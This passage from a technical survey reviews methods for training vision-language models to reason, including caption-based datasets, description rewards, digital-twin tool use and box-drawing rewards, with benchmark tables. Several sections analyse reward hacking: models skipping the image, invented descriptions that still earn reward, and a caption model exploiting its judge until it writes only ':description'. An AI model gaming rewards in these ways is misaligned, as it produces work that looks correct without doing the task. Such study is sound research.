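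DeepSeek-R1 then received the question and the description, with instructions to treat the description as an image and avoid phrases such as "based on the caption". A second prompt was used to replace any remaining references to a description with wording such as "the image shows". GPT-4o then removed examples with faulty reasoning or a wrong answer, leaving about 155,000 that covered science, mathematics, everyday scenes, and documents, charts and screens.

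Huang and colleagues call their four-step method modality bridging. They try to find out which details are needed to answer the question, instead of choosing a format for each type of image.

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets the image, the question and the correct answer, and writes a draft with a short description and some reasoning.
2. The same model gets the image, the question and its draft, and writes a detailed description containing everything needed to answer the question.
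3. DeepSeek-R1 reasons from that description and gives an answer.
4. Huang and colleagues keep the reasoning if the answer is correct, remove examples that contradict themselves and replace some words so that the text reads naturally.

Vision-R1 attached the original image to each surviving example. The examples came from two older collections totalling 360,000, and the final dataset has about 200,000. The word "wait" appears 585,719 times in the final dataset, almost three times per example. It appears 2,300 times in one of the older collections, which has 100,000 examples.

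### What a description loses

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why they added the draft. The image is a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati from 2009 to 2019, and the question asks for the rate in 2019. Without a draft, the description correctly gives the chart's subject, years and unit, and mentions that each year's rate appears above its bar, but it omits the rates. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing data and suggested 34.2 "as per real data", but the chart gives 40.1.

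With the draft, the description lists the rate for each year, from 49.9 in 2009 to 40.1 in 2019, and DeepSeek-R1 answers 40.1. But the description also states that the bar for 2019 shows 40.1, so DeepSeek-R1 has nothing to work out. It still writes "Let me check again" before repeating the number. An example like this can teach a model to sound careful without teaching it much about reading charts.

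The draft can also leak the answer. The model that writes it has seen the correct answer, which can pass through the draft into the description given to DeepSeek-R1, even if the image is too blurred to read. This is an inference from the procedure, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often it happens.

Good descriptions can nevertheless contain enough to answer many questions. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter text model captions in place of the images in ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems. With captions from the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the model answered more than 75 per cent correctly. Some of its errors came from faulty reasoning and others from details missing from the captions. If captions contain this much, a model can also learn to rely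 on them instead of looking at the image. This shortcut matters again for counterfactual coordinate scenes.

### What the filters catch

Yang and colleagues open with a figure in which DeepSeek-R1 fails a problem because GPT-4o's description of the image is incomplete. Yet they use GPT-4o to describe the circuits, charts, tables and most other images in their own dataset. The formal languages may help, since a missing resistor value is easier to notice in a formal circuit description than in a vague sentence. They could also have redrawn each chart from its Matplotlib code and compared it with the original, but they describe no such check and rely on filtering the finished reasoning.

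Comparing the final answer with the correct one works well for questions like the one about Kiribati. DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to guess 40.1, so if the description omits the numbers, the answer is usually wrong and the filter removes the example. The check is much weaker for multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each, and 400 of the descriptions lack a necessary detail. If DeepSeek-R1 solves the other 600 and guesses on these, it gets about 100 of the 400 right. The filter then keeps about 700 examples, and about one in seven has a description that lacks a necessary detail. The filter also keeps examples where DeepSeek-R1 recalls the correct answer from memory instead of using the description.

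A false statement about the image can also remain in the reasoning if it doesn't affect the answer. R1-Onevision used GPT-4o to check that the reasoning was correct, ended in the right answer and seemed to come from the image. But the published prompt for this check has a place only for the correct answer and the reasoning, not for the image. GPT-4o could therefore reject a passage that mentioned a caption, but it couldn't check whether a sentence beginning "the image shows" was true.

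Filtering also changes the mix of images, because those that are hard to describe in words are more likely to be removed. These are arguably the images on which a vision-language model most needs practice. Chen, Tu and colleagues built the VLAA-Thinking dataset in a similar way, with captions from GPT-4o and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They kept 26,672 of 30,000 examples from a set of mathematics problems that came with written descriptions, but only 6,528 of 20,523 from VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people. They left one large geometry dataset out of the supervised stage because the captions kept describing things that weren't there.

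SFT also trains the model to imitate any number that a 72B model read from a small label. If the 7B model in training can't read the label, it still learns to write a number there with confidence. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) avoids this problem when the image is a picture of a text question. The model first solves the question as ordinary text, and its correct solutions become the training targets for the picture version. No information is lost because both versions contain the same words, but this doesn't help with a photograph or a diagram. Visionary-R1 instead trains the model to write its own description before it reasons.

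### R1-Onevision's results

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their dataset with SFT, then used GRPO on 10,000 CLEVR questions about computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes. They rewarded accuracy and format. The table gives their reported results in per cent. In the vision-only version of MathVerse, the whole question appears inside the image.

| 7B model | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVerse, vision only | MathVista | WeMath |
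|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.4 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| SFT | 26.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | – | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 64.1 | 61.8 |

The gain on MathVista was 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 1,000. The gain on MathVision was 4.5 points, but this is only about 14 questions because Yang and colleagues used a version with 304 questions.

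SFT on the dataset raised the model's score by 0.9 points on MathVision and lowered it by 0.2 on MathVerse, which doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim of a significant improvement. Reinforcement learning without the dataset raised the MathVision score more, to 28.0. Adding SFT before reinforcement learning raised it by another 1.9 points, or about six questions. On this benchmark, the 155,000 examples of reasoning from a text-only model therefore seem to have contributed less than the 10,000 questions about coloured shapes used for reinforcement learning.

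That is a little evidence for generalisation, because CLEVR questions look nothing like competition mathematics. The model seems unlikely to have learned geometry from counting cubes. As with the box-drawing models, training on an easy task may have helped it use abilities it already had.

### Vision-R1: overthinking and length limits

Huang and colleagues also started with SFT. After this cold start, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers averaged 3,566 tokens, and its average score on MathVista, MathVerse and MM-Math fell from 49.6 to 44.5. The model had learned to reason at length like DeepSeek-R1, but its correct answers were mostly among the shorter ones. They call this the overthinking optimisation problem. Reinforcement learning with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer shortened the average answer only to 3,107 tokens and raised the average score only to 47.7.

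Their remedy, Progressive Thinking Suppression Training, limits answers to 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps and to 8,000 for the next 100. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and has the right format, and 0 otherwise. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result earns nothing, so GRPO favours correct answers that finish in time. Once the model has learned to reason more briefly, the higher limit lets it reason for longer on harder problems.

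The model samples 16 answers per problem in the first stage and 8 in the second, which keeps the maximum at 64,000 tokens per problem. A limit of 16,000 tokens per answer would allow only four answers within the same maximum. Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct answer. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, at least one answer is correct in 34 per cent of groups of four and 81 per cent of groups of sixteen.

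The table compares versions of the 7B model. Limits are in tokens, and the number after each limit is the group size.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MM-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 46.7 | 34.1 | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.6 | 52.6 | 28.8 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with the staged limits | 71.3 | 50.9 | 33.1 | 51.8 |
| SFT without reasoning, then the staged limits | 68.7 | 32.0 | 18.9 | 39.8 |
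| Cold start, then 16,000 × 16 throughout | 71.1 | 36.5 | 36.1 | 47.9 |
| Cold start, then 4,000 × 16 throughout | 72.6 | 51.4 | 39.0 | 54.3 |
| Cold start, then 4,000 × 16 and 8,000 × 8 (Vision-R1) | 73.5 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the short limit. With groups of 16 in both cases, cutting the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average by 6.4 points. Raising it to 8,000 in the second stage added only 1.1 points. This smaller gain is uncertain because Huang and colleagues tested the model every fifth step near the end of training and reported the best result, apparently on the same benchmarks. They also tried a third stage with a limit of 16,000, which produced more complex reasoning but no significant improvement.

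The finished model scored 73.5 on MathVista, equal to the 72B Qwen2.5-VL without this training and 0.4 points below OpenAI's o1, which scored 73.9. Its average gain across four benchmarks, including DynaMath, was 5.7 points. The 32B and 72B versions gained 11.0 and 8.9 points on average, but they were trained on about 20,000 more examples, so their larger gains don't show that the method works better on larger models.

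### Does the cold start help?

According to the table, the cold start added 3.6 points over reinforcement learning under the same limits. Two-thirds of this gain came from MM-Math. SFT on the same questions without the reasoning seriously hurt performance, so the model benefited from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and not just from more practice.

Chen, Tu and colleagues found the opposite with their similar dataset. SFT on 25,000 examples lowered the 3B Qwen2.5-VL's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.6, and SFT on 126,000 lowered it to 12.7. Adding GRPO after SFT did not reverse the decline. The instruction-trained 7B Qwen2-VL averaged 19.8 after SFT followed by GRPO, compared with 32.5 after GRPO alone. They argue that SFT teaches "pseudo reasoning", in which the model imitates the expert's style and becomes less able to explore.

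The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both projects SFT made a Qwen model worse at first, and Huang and colleagues recovered the lost performance only when they limited the length of the answers. Chen, Tu and colleagues trained their main models with GRPO for just 49 steps, which may be too few to undo the effects of SFT. The effect of SFT also depends on the starting model. When Huang and colleagues used their cold-start data to train an 11B Llama model, its MathVista score rose from 48.6 to 62.7 without any reinforcement learning. The Llama model was much weaker to begin with, so it had more to gain from imitating a good reasoner and less existing ability for SFT to damage.

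The quality of the teacher's reasoning may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start*, the teacher was the 32B Qwen2.5-VL, which sees the image and so doesn't reason from a text description. A cold start on 50,000 examples followed by GRPO raised the 7B model's average on four benchmarks from 49.5 to 55.7, and did better than either SFT or GRPO alone.

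In *ReVisual-R1*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40,000-example samples from R1-Onevision's data, Vision-R1's data and two text-only mathematics collections. The text-only data produced larger gains on both visual mathematics and text problems. One reason may be that the visual questions were too easy. Another model solved 96 per cent of a sample from Vision-R1's data, using 821 tokens on average, but 75 per cent of a sample from one of the text collections, using 8,208 tokens.

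### Beyond visual mathematics

ReVisual-R1 raises a problem for almost all of these results. Chen, Guo and colleagues gave the 7B model a cold start on 283,000 text-only examples, which increased its average score on six visual benchmarks, five of them mathematical, from 34.4 to 47.1. A higher score on visual mathematics can therefore come entirely from better reasoning, with no improvement in how the model reads pictures.

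Text-only training raised scores on MathVision by 21.3 points but on MathVista by only 2.3, so MathVista probably depends more on reading the image. Vision-R1's gain of 5.4 points on MathVista is therefore better evidence of visual improvement than a similar gain on MathVision would be. But it gained 16.4 points on MathVista's geometry problems, so its average gain on the other questions must have been smaller than 5.4. MathVista also takes most of its questions from older datasets, and many of these, such as Geometry3K, TabMWP and FigureQA, are among the sources of Vision-R1's cold-start data. This doesn't mean that the model saw the test questions, but MathVista is hardly an out-of-domain test for it.

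Huang and colleagues tested their data on general benchmarks only with the Llama model after SFT. Its score rose from 49.8 to 61.4 on MMStar, a broad test of vision-language models, and from 40.3 to 49.5 on HallBench, which tests for false statements about images. Its ChartQA score barely changed, from 83.4 to 83.9. These results are evidence that the data is good, but they don't show whether the finished Vision-R1 kept its general abilities after reinforcement learning.

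The broadest test of R1-Onevision is a benchmark of 942 school and university exam questions that Yang and colleagues made themselves. The 7B model's score rose from 32.1 to 36.2. Chemistry improved most, from 39.0 to 49.5, while mathematics rose by only 1.5 points. The reinforcement learning data contained neither subject. These results are better evidence of breadth than the mathematics benchmarks, but the questions are still exam problems, and their images are usually diagrams or tables.

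Results were worse on tests that depend mainly on perception. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reasoning models on 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. R1-Onevision-7B scored 55.7 per cent on perception and 44.2 on reasoning, the lowest of the six 7B models on both. Three of the other five had trained only with reinforcement learning, on far fewer reasoning examples. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-VL without further training did best on four perception benchmarks, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models that had SFT first did worst.

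They suggest that reasoning models attend less to the image, especially as the reasoning gets longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models attend less to visual tokens than the models they came from. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, since it could read the image early and then rely on the text it has generated. But a cold start on text written by a model that never saw the image does little to encourage looking back at it, and in both datasets the facts from the image were already written out before the reasoning began.

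## Visionary-R1: making the model describe the image before it reasons

In R1-Onevision and Vision-R1, other models described the images, and the descriptions served only to make training data. *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write its own description before it reasons, and rewards the description if it contains enough information to answer the question. The training uses only images with questions and short answers, with no supervised stage and no examples of written reasoning.

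### The shortcut

Xia and colleagues first tried the usual method, GRPO with accuracy and format rewards. The model learned to answer easy training questions correctly after writing a few empty words, but the same habit produced wrong answers on harder test questions. In one example, a table gives p-values for eight queries and the question asks how many are below 0.50. The GRPO model writes little more than that it needs to count them, and gets the count wrong. Visionary-R1 copies out all eight values and correctly counts four.

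Xia and colleagues conclude that the GRPO model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question. Their examples show that its reasoning is short, but a model can use an image while writing almost nothing about it. In *To Think or Not To Think*, the models that answered directly did better on spatial questions and puzzles than those that reasoned. Blanking the images, as the SeePhys Pro experiments did, would test the claim directly, but Xia and colleagues report no such control.

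### How a description earns its reward

1. The model receives the image and the question and writes eight responses. Each contains a description, then reasoning, then an answer, in separate tags. The prompt asks for an exhaustive description of objects, numbers, text and the relationships between them.
2. Rules compute the accuracy reward r_a and the format reward r_f.
3. The language model inside the same vision-language model receives the description and the question, without the image.
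4. Its prompt tells it to look for answers, explanations or words such as "because" in the description. If it finds any, it must reply "Hacking Sample". Otherwise it answers the question from the description alone.
5. If that answer is correct, the description reward r_c is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The total is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 × r_c

This is no longer a purely verifiable reward, because a learned model produces the answer that the rule checks.

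The description reward has a weight of only 0.1, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and well formatted, and two have sufficient descriptions. The totals are 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Without the description reward, all four would score 2 and the model would learn nothing from the question. If instead only two answers are correct, and one correct and one wrong answer have sufficient descriptions, the totals are 2.1, 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The advantages are then about 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so they depend mostly on whether the final answer is correct. The description reward therefore matters most on questions the model always gets right, which is where Xia and colleagues say the shortcuts develop. They don't discuss this effect, but it follows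 from their formulas.

The method also needs its penalty for drifting from the original model to shrink during training. The weight falls from 0.04 to zero along a cosine curve. When Xia and colleagues kept it at 0.04, the responses grew very long at around step 700 and became meaningless. When they kept it at 0.008, the model put brief reasoning in the description tags and left the reasoning tags empty, although the checking prompt was supposed to catch this. After training on chart questions, the full method scored about 61 on MathVista with either fixed weight, slightly below the untrained model's 61.5, and 64.6 with the cosine schedule.

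### Plain GRPO against the full method

Xia and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL on 272,600 questions from 11 public datasets, which cover photographs, charts, tables, diagrams, geometry, documents and simulated 3D scenes. They did not filter the questions. The table gives scores on two mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones.

| 3B model | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
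| Untrained | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| SFT on the short answers | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

The full method beat plain GRPO by 4.4 to 12.2 points. Xia and colleagues also say it surpasses GPT-4o on three of the benchmarks, but their table lists GPT-4o at 84.3 on MMBench, just above Visionary-R1.

To separate the effects of the method's parts, the researchers trained on one dataset at a time, using ChartQA for the two mathematics benchmarks and A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, for the other two.

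| 3B model | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| GRPO with a description | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| GRPO with a rewarded description | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Asking for a description added 3.9 points on average, and rewarding it added another 2.1, so about two-thirds of the gain came from asking for the description. A description also makes the response longer, and Xia and colleagues report that longer reasoning went with higher accuracy. They did not train a model to write equally long responses without a description, so some of the gain may come from length.

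The plain GRPO baseline is unusually weak. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to the same 3B model, using 39,000 visual reasoning questions from ViRL39K. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 34.9 to 38.0, with gains of 2.4 points on MathVista and 2.2 on MathVision. Xia and colleagues' statement that GRPO "does not work directly with VLMs" is therefore too broad. Their baseline was probably weak because their questions were unfiltered and often easy, rather than because of GRPO itself.

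### What a check without the image can detect

One of Xia and colleagues' examples shows a stem-and-leaf plot of the number of boxes in each of eleven shipments. The row "5 | 0 3 9" stands for shipments of 50, 53 and 59 boxes. The question is how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The correct answer is 0, but the model trained with plain GRPO answers 1. The first two descriptions below come from the trained models, and the other three are invented to test the reward.

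| Description | True? | Answer from the description alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eleven values correctly | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Explains stems and leaves but lists no values | Yes | A guess | Usually 0 |
| Lists the values, but with 59 misread as 56 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Lists the values, but with 68 misread as 86 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Lists eleven made-up values, none of them 56 | No | 0 | 1 |

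Although the prompt asks for an exhaustive description, an omission or error affects the reward only if it changes the answer to the question. The reward would therefore reinforce the made-up list as strongly as the true one. The description containing 86 would fail if the question were about the largest shipment, but each response is tested on only one question, which the model reads before it writes.

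The model trained with descriptions but no description reward wrote the description without values, yet still concluded correctly that no shipment had 56 boxes. It may have guessed, or it may have read the plot while reasoning, because the image stays in its context throughout. A description may therefore omit details that the model read from the image, or include details that its reasoning didn't use.

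Accurate descriptions can also receive no reward. In another of Xia and colleagues' examples, a chart shows online sales of electronics as 17.5 per cent of the total in 2013 and 23.2 per cent in 2018. The question asks for the predicted increase, and the dataset's answer is 23.2. A text-only model that subtracts correctly from a perfect description gets 5.7, so the description receives a reward of 0.

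#### Leaked answers and lucky guesses

Banning answers from descriptions is difficult. *CapRL* (2025), which trains models to write captions, gives the example of a question about the colour of a frisbee, where any useful description contains the answer because it mentions a red frisbee. Miao and colleagues describe writing the final answer into the description, instead of the evidence, as a key failure. They use a separate language model to check for this and set the reward to 0 when it finds an answer in the description, so the distinction between evidence and answer depends on that model's judgement.

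Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions weaken the check further, as they weaken the answer filter in Vision-R1. *CapRL* keeps only questions that require the image, whereas Xia and colleagues kept all of theirs. *CaptionQA* (2025), a test of caption quality, adds the option "Cannot answer from the caption" and scores it at 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of other options. With four other options this gives 0.30, compared with an average of 0.25 for guessing, so choosing it is better than guessing when the caption lacks the information. A caption that omits the needed fact can therefore score higher than one that supports a wrong answer, whereas in Visionary-R1 both score 0.

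#### Sufficient is not the same as true

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, use a similar reward, which they call a "blindfolded reasoner" test, with a separate 14B text model. On 979 descriptions, the model's verdicts agreed with those of three human annotators in 86.3 per cent of cases. In 9.2 per cent the model failed on a description that the annotators found sufficient, and in 4.5 per cent it succeeded on one that they found insufficient. Because the annotators judged whether the text led to the correct answer, not whether it matched the image, their agreement supports the test as a measure of sufficiency but does not show that the descriptions were true.

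In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded captions for answering questions, the reward kept rising late in training while the captions became less accurate. They suggest that the model adds details that the questions don't cover. The loss of accuracy in finished models looks small, as the CapRL model scored 66.9 on their accuracy test and the model it started from scored 67.8.

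To fix this, they split each caption into single statements and have a vision-language model check each one against the image. The table gives results for a 2B model on OCRBench, whose images contain text. Completeness is the share of questions that a text-only model can answer from the caption.

| Reward | Completeness | Accuracy of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
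| Accuracy only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The check against the image catches convenient details that the model invents, but it relies on a learned judge, which the model can exploit during training. *CapRL++* (2026) reports an extreme case with a different judge, which rated whole captions and gave short ones higher scores. During training the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description".

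*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) rejects scoring free-form descriptions because the scores depend too much on phrasing and redundancy. It instead uses a checklist of short questions about the visual facts each problem requires.

A description can evidently hold most of what a model gets from an image. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models describe images without seeing the question, then answer from the description alone. Across 17 benchmarks, each model scored on average only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when it answered from the image. The description will also contain the model's misreadings, which the experiment cannot detect because they affect both scores.

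### Vision-SR1: a separate update for the description

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a description if the same model can answer from it without the image. Visionary-R1 adds the description reward to the others and computes one advantage, whereas Vision-SR1 answers from the image and from the description in two separate passes. Each pass has its own advantages and drift penalty, and the two count equally in the update. The second pass lengthened training of a 7B model from about 10.5 hours to 13.

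Li, Yu and colleagues trained Visionary-R1 on 47,000 questions and compared it with a model trained on the same questions using only answer rewards. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Untrained | Answer rewards only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the Qwen models, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the gain and the description reward added less than two points. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from the format of the answers. The untrained 3B model scored 27.1 on HallusionBench, which consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should do much better. Answer format also affects the comparison in which Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9 on these benchmarks, below its own untrained starting model. Visionary-R1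 also scored below that model on RealWorldQA, a set of photographs taken from vehicles, by 56.9 to 65.4, and this result is harder to attribute to answer format.

Li, Yu and colleagues also measured shortcuts by counting cases in which the model's final answer was right but another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not reach it from the description. For the 3B model, the plain average of their seven figures is 8.4 per cent with the description reward and 9.1 per cent without it. For the 7B model, it is 8.7 per cent either way. They report a small improvement for both sizes, perhaps because they weight the benchmarks differently. On either calculation, the reward removed few of the shortcuts it was meant to prevent.

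Yang, Chen and colleagues found that giving Vision-SR1's description reward more weight did not systematically produce larger gains on the benchmarks where better perception would have helped most. Wang and colleagues had more success with their own description reward. Adding it to the answer reward raised scores by 2.0 to 3.4 points on three tests of fine visual detail and lowered them by less than a point on three reasoning benchmarks. Their training data included many questions about small details, which may explain why the reward helped more.

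### DT-R1: a description built by other vision models

A model cannot invent a convenient description of an image if other software writes the description. *Constructing and Interpreting Digital Twin Representations for Visual Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Unberath, November 2025) takes this approach in DT-R1, which trains a 7B language model that never receives the image. The model reads a request, such as outlining the object used to hold hot drinks, and plans which vision models to run and in what order. The choices include SAM 2 for outlines, Depth Anything 2 for distances and Qwen2.5-VL for object descriptions.

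The software runs the plan and returns a structured record of the scene, which Shen and Unberath call a digital twin. For each object, the record gives a path to its outline, its average depth and a description. The language model reasons over the record, writes Python code where it needs to calculate a distance or position, and gives an outline, a box or a text answer. Training skips the record's tokens, so GRPO reinforces the choice of tools and the reasoning, not the scene facts.

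The reward has five parts:

- 1 for using all the tags correctly and −1 otherwise
- 0.5 for a valid plan and −0.5 otherwise
- 0 for code that runs and −0.5 for code that fails
- 0.25 for identifying the type of task and 0 otherwise
- 1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one

An outline or box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5, while a language model judges text answers. With equal weights, an otherwise flawless response with a wrong result scores 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.75, the same as a response with a correct result but one tag missing.

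The format parts of the reward matter because the chain of steps breaks easily. On the middle level of JiTBench, a video test, the full reward gave an overlap score of 80.8. Rewarding only the task type and the result gave 29.8, and rewarding only tags and valid plans gave 52.3.

The closest comparison is JiT, an earlier system that also builds digital twins but does not train the language model. The table gives the average overlap of the outlines as a percentage.

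| Test | JiT | DT-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg, short requests | 61.8 | 74.6 |
| ReasonSeg, long requests | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| LLM-Seg40K (out of domain) | 48.5 | 64.1 |
| JiTBench, middle level (out of domain) | 76.6 | 80.8 |

The gain on LLM-Seg40K is good evidence that the training carries over to new images. Reinforcement learning's share of the overall performance is less clear, because Shen and Unberath don't report how the same language model did with the same tools before training.

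DT-R1 can still omit something a question needs, because the model writes its plan before it has any information about the scene, and the format allows only one plan. If the plan leaves out depth, the later code has no distances to work with. The vision models' errors also enter the record, and the language model cannot check them because it has no image. Shen and Unberath list the overhead of running several vision models for every request as a limitation.

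## Ground-R1: rewarding reasoning that points to parts of the image

A written description of an image doesn't show where each fact appears, so a reader can't easily check it against the picture. Several projects train models to point to regions of the image while they reason. Some models write the coordinates of a box or point beside each object they mention. Others also use software that crops the region, enlarges it and returns it to the model as new visual tokens. Researchers call this second approach "thinking with images", and it helps most when the relevant detail is small.

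In Visual-RFT the box was the answer, so a rule could compare it with a correct box. In Ground-R1 the box is a step towards an answer such as "a drinking glass". Most question-and-answer datasets include no correct box for that step, and several different boxes might work equally well. Ground-R1 and DeepEyes reward only the final answer and rely on this to teach the model to choose useful boxes. A later project, Thinking with Visual Grounding, built a dataset of correct regions and rewarded the model for matching them.

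### Ground-R1: one box, then an answer

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-R1*, trained the 7B Qwen2.5-VL to answer in two stages.

1. The model reads the question and the image, reasons briefly and gives one box. It does this four times for each question.
2. Software crops and enlarges each box. The model gets the crop together with the original image, reasons again and answers, twice for each crop.

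The model generates eight answers to each question. The basic reward scores the format and the correctness of the answer, but not the box. Cao and colleagues left out a supervised stage because imitation can change how a model chooses regions, and they wanted to study the choices it makes on its own.

A February 2026 version of the Ground-R1 paper groups boxes by the share of the image they cover and tracks their rewards during training. With standard GRPO, boxes covering more than 30 per cent of the image consistently earned more than smaller ones. The paper argues that small boxes therefore get negative advantages, so the model draws fewer of them and stops discovering cases where a small box would have helped.

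Suppose the question is what a person in the background is holding. The model draws four boxes and gives two answers for each. Boxes A and B each cover half the picture, and boxes C and D each cover 5 per cent. A large box will probably include the person wherever it is, but a small one has to be in the right place. Box C covers the person's hand and box D misses. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Half of the eight answers are correct, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The table shows the total advantage of each box's two answers.

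| Box | Share of image | Correct answers | GRPO | Compared within its size group | Full SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| B | 50% | 1 of 2 | 0 | −1.15 | 0.85 |
| C | 5% | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.85 |
| D | 5% | 0 of 2 | −2 | −1.15 | −3.15 |

Under GRPO, the large boxes gain 2 in total and the small ones lose 2. GRPO does not reinforce box C, although the box is exactly where it should be.

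#### What SRPO changes

The remedy from Cao and colleagues is Scale Relative Policy Optimization (SRPO). It divides the boxes into three groups by size and replaces the GRPO advantage with a sum of two parts:

A = (r − mean of r in the size group) / (standard deviation of r in the size group) + (b − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

Here r is the ordinary reward. The second reward, b, is 1 for answers whose boxes are in the size group with the highest average r, and 0 for the rest.

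The first part compares small boxes only with small boxes, as the diagnosis calls for, and box C now gets a positive score. But the second part favours whichever size already scores better on average, which in this example is the large one. The full formula gives the large boxes a total of 4 and the small ones −4, a stronger push towards large boxes than under GRPO.

The size groups are also coarse. They divide at one third and two thirds of the image, so boxes covering 2 per cent and 30 per cent fall in the same group. If all four boxes cover less than a third, SRPO does the same as GRPO. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model boxes houses and background instead of a parked car. Its box covers 22.5 per cent of the image and the SRPO model's covers 2.3 per cent, so the method would put both in one group. In another example, the two boxes cover 1.8 and 0.8 per cent, and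 neither is large by any of their definitions.

These points are interpretations of the published formulas, and the measured results did improve. In the training runs that Cao and colleagues plot, SRPO reached a higher average reward and a clearly higher IoU with the correct regions, and the gap widened after about 600 of the 1,000 steps. The table gives test scores on V-Star and HR-Bench, which contain very large photographs with small targets, and on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if particular objects are present.

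| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning, no boxes | Boxes, GRPO | Boxes, SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Star | 75.5 | 80.1 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.2 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 62.7 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 33.8 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| POPE | 83.6 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.8 |

SRPO beat GRPO on every test, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. The largest gain was on V-Star, where it amounts to four of the 191 questions. Drawing a box before answering helped more, adding 5.2 points on V-Star and 14.3 on MME-RealWorld-Lite even with standard GRPO.

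When Cao and colleagues used only the first part of SRPO, the V-Star score fell to 81.7, below GRPO's 85.3. Removing GRPO's preference for large boxes should have helped if that preference were the main obstacle. The second part alone scored 81.2, so the gain depends on combining the two, and the preference for large boxes doesn't explain why.

### DeepEyes: letting the model decide when to zoom

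Ground-R1 draws exactly one box for every question. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, let the model choose. After each stretch of reasoning it can answer or ask for a crop, up to six times. They started from the same 7B model and ran GRPO for 80 steps with 16 responses per question, again without a supervised stage. Their reward is

R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool

where R_tool is a bonus that the model gets only if it answers correctly and has zoomed in at least once. Nothing in the formula scores the boxes, so a crop of empty sky earns the bonus as long as the final answer is right.

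Zheng and colleagues did use correct boxes to select the training data. They dropped questions that the untrained model always or never got right. Of the visual search questions, they kept only those that could be solved by zooming in on the correct region.

They measured the IoU between the model's crops and the correct regions on V-Star during training, and describe three stages:

- In steps 0 to 20, the model zoomed in more and more often, but the IoU stayed low. Responses grew longer at first, then became much shorter from step 8.
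- In steps 20 to 45, it zoomed in very often and wrote longer responses, and both IoU and accuracy rose.
- In steps 45 to 80, it used fewer crops and shorter responses, while IoU and accuracy stayed high.

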